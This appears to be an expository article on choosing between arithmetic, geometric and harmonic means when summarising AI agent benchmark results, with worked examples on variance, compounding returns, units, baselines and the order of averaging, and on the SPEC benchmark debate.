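# Arithmetic and geometric averages of AI agent performance across tasks and time

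## The averages and what each one rewards

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task by taking a series of its own actions, such as running code, searching the web or placing trades. Developers and outside testers run agents on many tasks, often several times each, and combine the results into one number to rank the agents. This number is usually an ordinary average, the sum of the scores divided by the number of scores. Some testers instead multiply the scores or average their logarithms, and this change alone can reverse the ranking.

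An average is a single value that could replace every item in a list without changing a chosen property of the list. The arithmetic average preserves the sum, which is useful when the total matters, while the geometric average preserves the product, which is useful when the items multiply each other.

### Three means and the family they belong to

The arithmetic mean of n values is their sum divided by n. The geometric mean is the nth root of their product. The harmonic mean is n divided by the sum of their reciprocals. An agent that scores 90 on one task and 10 on another has an arithmetic mean of 50, a geometric mean of √(90 × 10) = 30, and a harmonic mean of 2/(1/90 + 1/10) = 18. An agent that scores 45 on both tasks has a mean of 45 on all three measures. The uneven agent therefore scores 5 points higher than the even one on the arithmetic mean but 15 points lower on the geometric mean.

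*One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (Nematallah, 2026), a guide to averages for computer scientists, distinguishes the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means by which gains each treats as equal. The arithmetic mean treats all one-point gains as equal, while the geometric mean treats all one per cent gains as equal, so raising a score from 10 to 11 helps as much as raising one from 90 to 99. The harmonic mean uses reciprocals, which makes it much more sensitive to low scores. Raising the uneven agent's 10 to 11 lifts its harmonic mean from 18 to 19.6, while raising its 90 to 99 lifts it only to 18.2.

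The averages also differ in how far one extreme result can move them. Suppose two programs run at the same speed and an engineer makes one of them ten times faster. Nematallah compares how much both would have to speed up to give the same mean: 5.5 times under the arithmetic mean, a little over 3 under the geometric and 1.8 under the harmonic. A very low score, however, moves the geometric mean more than the arithmetic. If an agent has ten equal scores and one falls to zero, the arithmetic mean drops by a tenth, but the geometric mean drops to zero. Anyone who wants geometric means of scores that include zeros therefore has to replace the zeros with a small positive value.

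All three are power means. To get the power mean with exponent p, raise each value to the power p, take the ordinary average, and undo the power at the end:

M_p = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + xₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The power mean is the arithmetic mean at p = 1 and the harmonic mean at p = −1. The formula is undefined at p = 0, so the value there is taken to be the limit as p approaches 0, which is the geometric mean. As p increases without bound, the power mean approaches the maximum, and as p decreases without bound, it approaches the minimum.

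| Exponent p | Name | Uneven agent (90, 10) | Even agent (45, 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | Minimum | 10 | 45 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 18 | 45 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 30 | 45 |
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 50 | 45 |
| 2 | Root mean square | 64 | 45 |
| ∞ | Maximum | 90 | 45 |

The uneven agent's average never falls as the exponent increases, and the same is true for any list of non-negative values. Cook (2009) states the theorem as M_r ≤ M_s whenever r ≤ s. The harmonic mean therefore never exceeds the geometric, and the geometric never exceeds the arithmetic. If all the values are positive, means with different exponents are equal only when the values are all the same. If any value is zero, every mean with an exponent at or below zero is also zero. The exponent therefore sets compensability, the degree to which a high score can offset a low one. For these two agents, the ranking flips at an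 exponent of about 0.74.

### Averaging logarithms

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, since log(ab) = log a + log b. The logarithm of the geometric mean is therefore the arithmetic mean of the logarithms. *Why ratios want geometric means* (wchargin, 2020) describes calculating the geometric mean by converting the ratios to a scale where adding makes sense, averaging them there, and converting the result back. Converting back preserves order because larger numbers have larger logarithms, so agents get the same ranking by average log score as by geometric mean.

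The order of the two operations matters. If the evaluator averages first and then takes the logarithm, the ranking is the same as under the arithmetic average, because the logarithm only changes the scale. For the uneven agent, the base-10 log of the average is log 50 = 1.70, while the average of the logs is (1.95 + 1.00)/2 = 1.48, which is log 30.

The log of an average is never smaller than the average of the logs. This follows from Jensen's inequality, a general result about curves that bend one way, and the online reference MathWorld uses it to derive the inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means in one step. The uneven agent's scores of 90 and 10 show why the inequality holds. Both are 40 points from the mean of 50, but going from 50 to 90 adds only 0.26 to the base-10 logarithm, while going from 50 to 10 subtracts 0.70, so the two deviations don't cancel and the average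 of the logs is below the log of 50.

### What variance costs

How much does unevenness take off the geometric mean? There is a handy approximation, and *Tipping points in fitness landscape of heterogeneous populations* (2024), a paper on population growth, derives it in a few lines. Write μ for the arithmetic mean and σ² for the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Express each value as μ(1 + Y), where Y is its deviation as a fraction of the mean. Then:

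1. The logarithm of each value is log μ + log(1 + Y), using natural logarithms.
2. For small Y, log(1 + Y) is close to Y − Y²/2.
3. On averaging, the Y term vanishes, because deviations from a mean cancel. The average of Y² is σ²/μ². The average logarithm is therefore about log μ − σ²/2μ².
4. Undoing the logarithm, again for small deviations, gives

geometric mean ≈ μ − σ²/2μ

The geometric mean is approximately the arithmetic mean, minus the variance divided by twice the arithmetic mean. The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank applies this formula to the numbers 3 and 1 in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment* (2011). Their arithmetic mean is 2 and their variance is 1, so the formula gives 1.75. The exact geometric mean is √3, about 1.73.

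The approximation gets worse as the spread grows, and it ignores whether an outlier is high or low. Rodin (2014), in *Variance and the Inequality of Arithmetic and Geometric Means*, worked out the highest and lowest geometric means possible for a given mean and variance. The highest comes from a list in which all values but one are equal and slightly below average, and the other is high. The lowest comes from a list in which all values but one are equal and slightly above average, and the other is low. For example, suppose five test scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 20. Scores of 40, 40, 40, 40 and 90 have a geometric mean of 47.0, while scores of 60, 60, 60, 60 and 10 have one of 41.9. The formula gives 46 for both. Calling the geometric mean "the arithmetic mean with a penalty for variance" is therefore a bit loose, because at equal variance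 the penalty is a good deal larger for one very low score than for one very high score.

Rodin also reports older bounds, due to Cartwright and Field, on the gap between the two means. The gap is at least σ² divided by twice the largest value and at most σ² divided by twice the smallest. The approximation divides σ² by twice the mean, so it always falls between these bounds, which are close together when the values are.

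### A steady agent and a volatile one

Now let the results compound. A steady agent multiplies its stake by 1.1 every period. A volatile agent multiplies its stake by 2 or by 0.4, with equal chance. The volatile agent's arithmetic mean factor is (2 + 0.4)/2 = 1.2, better than the steady agent's. Its geometric mean factor is √(2 × 0.4), about 0.89, which means shrinkage. (The approximation gives 0.93 here, since deviations of two thirds of the mean are hardly small.)

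After 20 periods, the steady agent has 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, times its stake. The volatile agent has a mean outcome of 1.2²⁰, or about 38, times its stake. Its median outcome, with ten good periods and ten bad ones, is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, times its stake.

Both are correct. Swapping one bad period for a good one multiplies the final stake by five, so outcomes vary widely: 12 good periods out of 20 leave 2.7 times the stake, 14 leave 67 times, and 20 leave just over a million times. A volatile agent needs at least 14 good periods to beat its average of 38 times the stake, which happens in under 6 per cent of runs. Those runs account for 96 per cent of the average. About three runs in four lose money, and 87 per cent finish behind the steady agent.

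*Lecture 4* (Young, 2009), a set of notes on products of random numbers, explains that as the number of factors grows, extreme outcomes become exponentially rarer but also exponentially larger, so they continue to affect the mean. The typical product instead follows the average logarithm of the factors. In one exercise, a stock doubles each year with probability 3/8 and otherwise halves. Its expected yearly factor is 17/16, so its expected value grows, but over 30 years a buyer has only about a one in nine chance of breaking even or better.

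This also makes the average hard to measure. *Random multiplicative processes*, a teaching page on the same mathematics, warns that simulated averages will fluctuate widely until there are enough trials to include the rare events. Suppose a tester runs the volatile agent ten times for 20 periods each. More often than not, none of the ten runs will reach 14 good periods, so the measured average will be at most about 13, while the true value is 38.

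The arithmetic mean is still appropriate when results add instead of multiplying. Suppose the odds in each period don't change, but the owner resets the stake to the same size after every period, banking any profit and topping up any loss. The volatile agent then gains 1.0 stake or loses 0.6, for an average profit of 0.2 a period against the steady agent's 0.1. Over 20 periods, the volatile agent makes an average profit of 4 stakes against 2 and finishes ahead in about three runs out of four.

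*Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) draws the same contrast with a coin toss that turns a dollar into $1.50 or $0.60. A player who stakes one dollar on every toss makes money over time at the expected rate. If the player instead stakes all their wealth each time, the gains and losses multiply, and a typical player's wealth shrinks even though expected wealth still grows. Peters and Gell-Mann argue that a gamble has no definite value until it is specified how the gamble repeats. The Kelly criterion, a rule for what fraction of one's wealth to stake, assumes the multiplicative case.

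### Spread across tasks, runs and periods

The volatile agent's problem is that its results vary from one period to the next, and those results compound. Agents also vary in two other ways, so saying only that an agent has "high variance" doesn't specify which kind. Spread across tasks is how much an agent's performance differs from task to task. Spread across runs is how much it differs between repeated attempts at the same task, which is common with language models because they usually generate their answers with some randomness.

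For test scores, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the total variance into these two parts: the variance between questions in the model's expected score, and the variance between its scores on repeated answers to the same question, averaged over questions. Averaging over more runs shrinks the second part toward zero but not the first, which remains as long as some questions are harder for the model than others.

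Two agents can have the same total variance but divide it differently between tasks and runs of the same task. If a specialist succeeds 90 per cent of the time on half the tasks and 10 per cent on the rest, and a generalist succeeds 50 per cent of the time on every task, both average 50 per cent. With a success scored as 1 and a failure as 0, a single attempt at a randomly chosen task has a variance of 0.25 for either agent. The specialist's variance is 0.16 across tasks and 0.09 across runs, while all of the generalist's is across runs.

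The geometric mean of the success rates on the tasks is 30 per cent for the specialist and 50 per cent for the generalist, so it penalises spread across tasks. The average of pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, instead favours the specialist, at 41 per cent against 25 per cent for two attempts. This average multiplies within each task and adds across tasks, so for a given average success rate it rewards spread across tasks while penalising spread across runs.

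Luck that varies between parallel copies of an agent has a different effect from luck that varies between periods, a point Frank makes about genes. If all carriers of a gene have good and bad years together, the variance greatly reduces the gene's long-term success. But if each of very many carriers has independent luck, the variance hardly matters, and selection favours the gene with the higher arithmetic mean. Frank says the slogan "natural selection maximizes geometric mean fitness" misleads about as often as it helps.

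By the same arithmetic, pooling can make the volatile agent's money grow faster than the steady agent's. If an owner runs ten copies with independent luck, pools the money after each period and divides it equally again, the variance of the pooled factor falls from 0.64 to 0.064, and its geometric mean rises from 0.89 to about 1.17, above the steady agent's 1.1. If the ten copies all win and lose together, as copies of one model trading in one market might well do, pooling changes nothing and the geometric mean stays at 0.89.

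## Deciding what the summary number has to answer

Before choosing between averages, an evaluator has to decide what the summary number is for. Nematallah distinguishes two purposes. A mean can estimate a typical value, as when a tester runs an agent on the same task twenty times and averages the results so that chance variation cancels out. It can also be used to rank agents, as when a tester has two agents' results on the same set of tasks and wants the better agent to get the better score.

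For an estimate, Nematallah chooses the mean based on the distribution of the data, using the arithmetic mean if the values follow a bell curve, the geometric mean if their logarithms do, and the harmonic mean if their reciprocals do. For a score, the distribution doesn't matter. Suppose one agent takes 1 minute on one task and 100 minutes on another, while a second agent takes 11 minutes on each. The first agent has the lower geometric mean, 10 minutes against 11, but needs 101 minutes to finish both tasks, while the second needs 22. If a user is waiting for both tasks, the geometric mean ranks the wrong agent first, however the times are distributed.

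When the logarithms of a quantity follow a bell curve, the geometric mean of a sample estimates the median, not the long-run average. A firm budgeting for a year of agent costs needs the long-run average, because its total bill is the sum of the individual costs.

### Nematallah's five steps

For scores, Nematallah gives a procedure:

1. Name the quantity to maximise or minimise, and decide whether absolute or relative changes in it matter more.
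2. Find something measurable that is related to this quantity.
3. If relative changes matter more, take the geometric mean of the measurements.
4. If absolute changes matter more, take the arithmetic mean when the measurement is directly proportional to the quantity, and the harmonic mean when it is inversely proportional.
5. For an arithmetic or harmonic mean, take the weights from whatever else varies in that proportion, and scale them to sum to one.

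Suppose a firm has a queue of 60 support tickets and 40 code reviews and wants an agent to clear it in the fewest hours. Every hour saved counts the same, so absolute changes matter. The firm measures tasks per hour, which is inversely proportional to time, so the procedure gives the harmonic mean. The total time also depends on the number of tasks of each kind, so the weights are 0.6 for tickets and 0.4 for reviews.

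| | Tickets per hour | Reviews per hour | Hours for the queue | Weighted harmonic mean | Weighted arithmetic mean | Unweighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30 | 2 | 22.0 | 4.5 | 18.8 | 7.7 |
| Agent B | 20 | 3 | 16.3 | 6.1 | 13.2 | 7.7 |

Agent B clears the queue almost six hours sooner. Only the harmonic mean ranks it first, and dividing the 100 tasks by that mean gives the exact total hours. The arithmetic mean favours agent A, and the unweighted geometric mean gives a tie.

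Nematallah derives Amdahl's law, a standard formula for how much a program speeds up when one part of it runs faster, as a case of the same weighted harmonic mean. If coding takes half of a project's time and an agent does it ten times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.5/10 + 0.5/1), or about 1.8. The number of successes, by contrast, is proportional to the success rate, so someone who wants the most successes should take the arithmetic mean of the rates for each kind of task, weighted by how many requests of that kind arrive.

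Step 1 requires most of the judgement, since the later steps are almost mechanical. The procedure also assumes that the measurement is directly or inversely proportional to the quantity that matters, which is not true of many agent scores. For example, an answer marked 80 out of 100 may be worth ten times as much as one marked 40 if the user can send out the better answer unedited. In such cases, the evaluator can convert each mark into its value, average the values, and convert the result back into a mark.

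### The general form of an average

This recipe of converting, averaging and converting back covers far more than one special case. In 1930 the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Mitio Nagumo independently proved that every average meeting a short list of conditions has this form. Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, gives the conditions:

- The order of the values makes no difference.
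- A small change in a value never makes the average jump.
- Raising any value raises the average.
- If all the values are equal, the average equals them too.
- Replacing every value in a subgroup with the subgroup's own average leaves the overall average unchanged.

If all five hold, there is a continuous function f, always rising or always falling, such that

M(x₁, …, xₙ) = f⁻¹( (f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ)) / n )

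Here f⁻¹ is the inverse of f. The mean is arithmetic when f(x) = x, geometric when f(x) = log x, and harmonic when f(x) = 1/x. Kiss and Shulman (2026) proved in *N-ary quasi-arithmetic means and families without regularity* that the condition about small changes follows from the others.

The median does not meet the subgroup condition. The scores 10, 20, 90, 60 and 70 have a median of 60. Replacing each of the first three scores with their median, 20, gives 20, 20, 20, 60 and 70, which has a median of 20. So if a benchmark reports a median for each domain and a median over all scores, replacing the scores in a domain with that domain's median can change the overall median.

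The theorem doesn't specify which f to use. In *What Does the "Mean" Really Mean?*, Singpurwalla and Lai (2020) consider this its weakness, since neither Kolmogorov nor Nagumo gave much guidance on choosing f. How the evaluator measured the results and how much risk the user will accept both narrow the choice.

### Units and zero points

A ranking shouldn't change when costs are converted from dollars to cents. Suppose agent A takes 10 minutes on one job and spends 4 dollars on another, while agent B takes 6 minutes and spends 7 dollars. The arithmetic mean of the two numbers is 7 for A and 6.5 for B, so B ranks first because lower is better. In cents, the means are 205 and 353, so A ranks first. The geometric means are 6.3 for A and 6.5 for B with dollars, and 63 and 65 with cents, so A ranks first in both units.

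No other average that treats the items alike passes this test. The argument takes four steps, for positive measurements and an average M:

1. Suppose an agent's measurements x₁, …, xₙ have the average m. An imaginary agent that gets m on every item ties with it.
2. Now change the units, multiplying each item i by its own factor rᵢ. The tie has to survive, so M(r₁x₁, …, rₙxₙ) = M(r₁m, …, rₙm).
3. On the right-hand side, m multiplies every item alike. By the same reasoning about ties, a shared factor has to pass straight through the average, so the right-hand side equals m × M(r₁, …, rₙ).
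4. Therefore M(r₁x₁, …, rₙxₙ) = M(r₁, …, rₙ) × M(x₁, …, xₙ). The only continuous functions that turn products into products in this way are products of powers, x₁^c₁ × … × xₙ^cₙ. The powers must sum to one for equal values to average to themselves. If all items count alike, each power is 1/n, and the result is the geometric mean.

If some items count more than others, they are raised to different powers and the result is a weighted geometric mean. Marichal reports a more general theorem by János Aczél and colleagues, which covers summaries that are not averages. Under this theorem, if the unit for each item is chosen separately, the summary must be a product of functions of the individual items.

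Measurements can be on different scales even when they share a unit. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compares the energy that language models use on seven benchmarks. Doubling the number of questions in one benchmark roughly doubles every model's energy on it, just as a change of unit would. The study therefore uses the geometric mean for energy, so that a benchmark's length can't affect the ranking. It uses the arithmetic mean for scores. The rankings by geometric mean and by total energy had a correlation of at least 0.985, so the choice hardly mattered in practice. *PRISM* (2025), which evaluates a system for searching financial documents, uses a weighted geometric mean of three ratios for the same reason. Each ratio compares the system with a deployment requirement, and changing a requirement rescales that ratio equally for every system.

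The argument about units is weaker for success rates because they all share one natural unit, the fraction of attempts, and adding questions to a benchmark doesn't rescale them. Marichal's survey shows that when all items share a unit, changing that unit doesn't change the ranking any power mean produces, so an evaluator needs some other reason to use a geometric mean of success rates.

The geometric mean also depends on where zero lies. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation. Mapping Evaluation Measures to Interval Scales* (2021), a paper on scoring search engines, illustrates this with temperatures, where Paris has a higher geometric mean than Rome in Celsius but a lower one in Fahrenheit. The same can happen to agents on multiple-choice tests, where guessing among four options earns 25 per cent on average. An agent that scores 80 and 30 on two tests has a geometric mean of 49,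 ahead of 47 for an agent that scores 50 and 45. If the evaluator subtracts 25 points from each score to correct for guessing, the means become 17 and 22, and the order flips. The arithmetic mean puts the first agent ahead by 7.5 points in both cases. Among averages of the Kolmogorov–Nagumo form, only the arithmetic mean always preserves the ranking when both the unit and the zero point change.

A comparison can pass such a test without being useful. In *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers*, Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs (2025) call a comparison meaningful if its truth doesn't depend on arbitrary choices of scale. They grant that comparisons of geometric means are meaningful when the units are independent, but question whether they are useful. The geometric mean of minutes and dollars doesn't measure the firm's total cost. If the firm knows what a minute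 is worth in dollars, it should convert the minutes to dollars and add the two amounts.

### The average as an attitude to risk

The function f can also be read as a utility function u, which economists use to describe a person's attitude to risk. It gives the worth of each outcome to that person. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount the person would accept in its place, given by u⁻¹(average of u). *Fluctuation theorems and expected utility hypothesis* (2023) notes that this is the Kolmogorov–Nagumo average with u in place of f. The two ideas developed together, and *Utility and Means in the 1930s* (Muliere and Parmigiani, 1993) traces how Kolmogorov and Bruno de Finetti took part in one debate about means and certainty equivalents.

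Choosing an average means choosing how much expected value to give up for certainty. Suppose a user will give an agent one job, and the output is equally likely to be worth $90 or $10. A user who values money in proportion to its amount would accept as little as a sure $50 instead of this gamble, which is the arithmetic mean. A user with logarithmic utility would accept as little as $30, the geometric mean, and one with the utility function −1/x would accept as little as $18, the harmonic mean.

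*Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Stopping Problems in Discrete Time* (2017) points out that a certainty equivalent is approximately a weighted combination of the expected value and the variance. For power means the weight is simple. With arithmetic mean μ, variance σ² and exponent p,

M_p ≈ μ − (1 − p)σ²/2μ

At p = 0 this is the approximation for the geometric mean that the previous section derived. The penalty doubles for the harmonic mean, vanishes for the arithmetic mean and becomes a bonus when p is above 1. (Utility functions also serve as training objectives for agents that have to avoid risk.)

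Interpreting the geometric mean as aversion to risk works for graded outcomes such as money or hours, but it fails for success rates. The specialist and the generalist of the previous section have the same average success rate, so a user who gives either agent one random task has the same chance of success. Since the task can only succeed or fail, the user's attitude to risk gives no reason to prefer either agent. The generalist still has the higher geometric mean, because the specialist does badly on half the tasks. Aversion to risk can't justify ranking the generalist higher, but a need for both kinds of task to succeed could.

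### A decision table for agents

These considerations lead to different averages for different uses of an agent.

| How the results combine | What to compute | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tasks with additive value, such as a queue of tickets | Arithmetic mean of task values, weighted by how often each kind of task arises | A success is worth the same whatever happens on other tasks |
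| Steps that must all succeed, such as the stages of a software release | Share of whole runs that succeed, or the product of the steps' success rates | For the product, each rate counts only runs in which the earlier steps succeeded |
| Stakes that carry over, such as a trading account | Average logarithm of the growth factors | Gains and losses stay in the account |
| Abilities that are jointly required, such as accuracy and clarity in a report | Geometric mean of graded scores, or the minimum if nothing can make up for a weakness | Zero means a complete lack of the ability |
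| Tasks with no natural weights | Geometric mean for times and costs; arithmetic mean with stated weights for success rates | For times and costs, equal percentage changes matter equally |

The choice of summary number is most debatable when a task requires several abilities together. *VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that produce long videos, scores each video on how well it meets its specification, how consistent it is and how plausible it looks. Scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 have the same arithmetic mean as scores of 1, 0.75 and 0.05, but the geometric means are 0.60 and 0.335. *VAHBench* rejects the minimum because it ignores every improvement outside the weakest quality. However, 0.335 is nearly seven times the weakest score. If a plausibility of 0.05 makes a video unusable, the geometric mean is too generous, and the evaluator needs the minimum or a pass mark for each quality.

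Nematallah's example of tasks with no natural weights is a standard suite of test programs in which one takes 503 seconds and another 113, though nobody thinks the longer one is 4.5 times as important. The geometric mean stops the longer program from dominating, but it isn't neutral. Halving the time on a ten-second task exactly offsets doubling the time on a ten-hour task, which few users who need both would accept.

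One agent can belong in several rows. An evaluator may have to multiply a coding agent's results across the steps of each job, because those steps compound, and then add up the jobs it finishes over a week.

### Why the order of averaging matters

Agent results have several levels: checks within a run, runs of a task, tasks within a domain, and domains within a benchmark. When some levels use an arithmetic average and others use a geometric one, the order of averaging changes the final number.

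Suppose a task has two checks, each of which an agent passes in half of its runs, and the task counts as done only if both pass, a rule known as conjunctive grading. The share of runs that succeed can be anywhere from zero, if every run that passes one check fails the other, to half, if the same runs pass both. Multiplying the two averages gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is right if the checks are independent, but the averages alone aren't enough to tell whether they are. The range stays wide with more checks. If five checks each pass in 90 per cent of runs, anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent of runs could pass all five, while the product is 59 per cent.

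For two quantities X and Y, the gap has an exact size:

average of (X × Y) = (average of X) × (average of Y) + covariance of X and Y

The covariance is positive when X and Y tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. In the example with two checks, it can range from −0.25 to 0.25. An evaluator who wants to know how often the whole job succeeds therefore has to multiply X and Y within each run, then average the products across runs.

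Ou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *InfoOrgBench*, follow this order. In their benchmark of 150 tasks, agents sort scattered records, such as sentences from meeting summaries, into nested folders. Each task's score is the folders' agreement with the original hierarchy multiplied by a "folder economy" factor, which falls when the agent creates needless single-item folders. Ou and colleagues multiply these two parts within each task, average the 50 tasks in each of three families, and then average the families. They warn that multiplying averaged parts instead "would change the estimand", the quantity the score estimates. Folder economy never falls below 0.8, which limits the possible difference to 5 points out of 100. That is still more than the gap between many systems ranked next to each other in their results.

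The same benchmark computes its measure of agreement from recall and precision. Recall is the share of the original relations between records that the agent's folders reproduce, and precision is the share of the relations in the agent's folders that are correct. Ou and colleagues average each over the levels of the hierarchy, so that the more numerous relations at the upper level don't dominate, and then take the harmonic mean of the two. Suppose an agent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2 at one level, and the reverse at the other. Averaging first gives 0.6 for both precision and recall, so their harmonic mean is also 0.6. Taking the harmonic mean at each level first gives 0.33 at both levels, so the average is 0.33. Averaging first lets good precision at one level make up for poor precision at the other.

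If every level uses an arithmetic mean, the order of averaging affects only the weights, but the weights can still change a ranking. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) reports results on a full set of 80 coding, 50 office, 60 security and 70 web tasks, and on a pilot set with ten tasks from each domain. Both overall scores are averages over tasks, so coding has 31 per cent of the weight in the full set and 25 per cent in the pilot. Suppose two agents both score 60 on security and web tasks, but one scores 80 on coding and 40 on office work, and the other does the reverse. They tie at 60 under the pilot's weights, but under the full set's weights the better coder leads by 62.3 to 57.7. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark of agents doing production work, avoids this by averaging within each of its six domains and then giving the domains equal weight. The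 drawback is that a task in a small domain counts for more than a task in a large one.

A geometric mean over tasks is especially sensitive to the order of averaging, because a single attempt often scores either 0 or 1. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90 per cent of attempts at each of 100 tasks, independently. Averaging each task's runs first gives a geometric mean of 0.9 across tasks. If the evaluator instead takes the geometric mean across tasks within each run, one failure makes that run's score 0, and only about one run in 38,000 scores above 0.

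## Averaging speeds, costs and errors measured as ratios

Testers often report a result as a ratio to a baseline. For example, a program might run 1.5 times as fast as a reference version, or a forecast might have 80 per cent of a simple method's error. Ratios put short and long tasks on one scale, but averaging them can make the ranking depend on which baseline the tester picked.

### A ranking that flips with the baseline

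Suppose agent X takes 10 minutes on one task and 40 on another, while agent Y takes 20 minutes on each.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, minutes | 10 | 40 | 25 | 20 |
| Y, minutes | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Y's time divided by X's | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 |
| X's time divided by Y's | 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 | 1 |

Using the arithmetic mean of the ratios, Y appears 25 per cent slower than X when X is the baseline, and X appears 25 per cent slower than Y when Y is the baseline. Using the geometric mean, they tie with either baseline. Y's total time is shorter, at 40 minutes against 50 for X.

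The two arithmetic results seem to conflict because changing the baseline implicitly changes the workload, and each result is correct for its own workload. Dividing by X's times assumes that X spends equal time on the two kinds of task, which means four copies of task 1 for every copy of task 2. X needs 80 minutes for that workload and Y needs 100. Dividing by Y's times assumes that Y spends equal time on each kind, which means one copy of each task. X needs 50 minutes for that workload and Y needs 40.

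Of two agents, the one with the lower total time will finish a known set of tasks first. The geometric mean of the ratios of their times gives the typical factor between them, if a doubling on one task counts as exactly offsetting a halving on another. Similarly, the agent with the lower total cost is cheaper for the whole set, and the geometric mean of the cost ratios gives the typical factor between their costs.

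### The dispute over computer benchmarks

Computer engineers have argued for forty years about how to average ratios. Fleming and Wallace (1986) warned in *How not to lie with statistics* that arithmetic means of normalised results lead to mistaken conclusions, and recommended the geometric mean. The ratio of two geometric means equals the geometric mean of the ratios, so the baseline cancels out. Changing the baseline is like changing the unit separately for each program, so the argument from units supports the geometric mean here too.

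Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that a consistent answer can still be wrong. Smith reasons that one computer is faster than another if it finishes the same programs in less time, so a summary of times should be proportional to total time and a summary of speeds inversely proportional to it. The arithmetic mean of times and the harmonic mean of speeds meet these requirements, but the geometric mean meets neither requirement.

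Smith makes the point with an example from Fleming and Wallace's own paper, in which two programs have weights of 0.6 and 0.4:

| | Program 1 | Program 2 | Weighted arithmetic mean | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor X | 20 | 40 | 28 | 26.4 |
| Processor Y | 10 | 80 | 38 | 23.0 |
| Processor Z | 40 | 20 | 32 | 30.3 |

Processor Y is the slowest by weighted time and the fastest by geometric mean. Smith recommends adding up the times first, then dividing by the baseline's total. For agents X and Y, this gives 40/50 = 0.8 with X as the baseline and 50/40 = 1.25 with Y as the baseline. These are reciprocals, so the comparison is the same with either baseline. A tester who has the raw times and knows the workload therefore doesn't need a geometric mean to avoid the baseline problem.

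Computers with equal geometric means may have equal running times only on one particular mix of programs, or on none. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a textbook supplement, gives an example in which computer A takes 1 second on one program and 1,000 on another, while B takes 10 and 100. Their geometric means are equal, but B finishes the pair about nine times as fast. They would tie only on a workload that ran the first program 100 times as often as the second. For three or more computers, generally no workload reproduces the geometric means. For instance, agents X and Y tie at 60 minutes on two copies of task 1 and one of task 2, but they don't tie on any other mix. An agent Z that takes 16 minutes on task 1 and 25 on task 2 has the same geometric mean, 20 minutes, but finishes that workload in 57 minutes, so no workload produces a three-way tie.

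The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), which publishes widely used suites of test programs, still uses the geometric mean. According to *Benchmarking*, a university lecture, the tester runs each program three times, compares the times with those of a reference machine, takes the median for each program, and takes the geometric mean across programs. SPEC can't know which programs a buyer will run, or how often, so it can't add up the times for the buyer's workload. Nematallah supports the geometric mean for such suites but points out that the reference machine is unnecessary, because its times cancel out of any comparison between two computers.

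The geometric mean reduces the effect of extreme results but doesn't eliminate it. Iqbal and John (2010), in *Confusion by All Means*, examined about 2,000 published results for each half of SPEC's 2006 suite. One of the 12 integer programs, a simulation of quantum mechanics, was easy to split across processor cores, and manufacturers tuned their compilers to exploit this. Each of the ten top-ranked machines ran it more than 600 times as fast as the reference machine. If the other 11 programs ran 30 times as fast, one result of 600 would raise the geometric mean from 30 to 38.5 and the arithmetic mean from 30 to 77.5.

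Mashey (2004), in *War of the Benchmark Means*, argues that the right way to average depends on what is known about the workload. The owner of a large computer who knows which programs it runs and how often should calculate a weighted total, as Smith wanted. A buyer reading SPEC results usually doesn't know this about their own workload. For that buyer, Mashey treats the suite as a sample from a larger population of programs and asks how two machines typically compare across that population. Mashey (2005) calls the first approach algebraic and the second statistical.

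The statistical approach treats A's time divided by B's as just as valid as B's divided by A's, so the average shouldn't depend on which ratio is used. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios meets that requirement. If the logarithms are also normally distributed, they yield a confidence interval, which a geometric mean alone doesn't provide. But the sample has to be representative and not too small, the measurements have to be repeatable, and the ratios should vary little between inputs. The last two conditions are harder to meet with agents, since one agent may take 10 minutes on a task today and 30 tomorrow.

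Iqbal and John tested the bell-curve assumption on the SPEC results. Of the 2,125 machines with integer results, only 25 per cent passed the Shapiro–Wilk test on the logarithmic scale, against 17 per cent on the ordinary scale. When they removed the quantum simulation, more than 97 per cent passed on the logarithmic scale. This is limited support for the assumption, because a test on 11 programs can detect only large departures from a bell curve. Their advice to publish the standard deviation divided by the mean alongside the average is more useful in practice. Every machine for which this figure exceeded 1 failed all three of their tests on the logarithmic scale, so a high value is a sign that a few programs may be driving the result.

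The choice of mean matters more when speeds vary widely. Smith compared the means for two programs, holding one at a speed of 1. With the other at a speed of 2, the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means are 1.5, 1.41 and 1.33. With the other at 1,000, they are 500.5, 31.6 and 2.0. Only the harmonic mean reflects the time saved, because even an infinitely fast second program would only halve the total time. Citron, Hurani and Gnadrey later considered the choice between the harmonic and geometric means in 2006 and concluded, as Nematallah reports it, that any mean would do, but that depends on how widely the speeds vary.

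Nematallah responds to Citron and colleagues with results from more than 9,000 machines. The arithmetic and harmonic means are strongly correlated across these machines, but someone choosing between two of them can still get a different ranking from each mean. One Supermicro server has a slightly higher arithmetic mean than an NEC server, but the NEC server's harmonic mean is 19 per cent higher.

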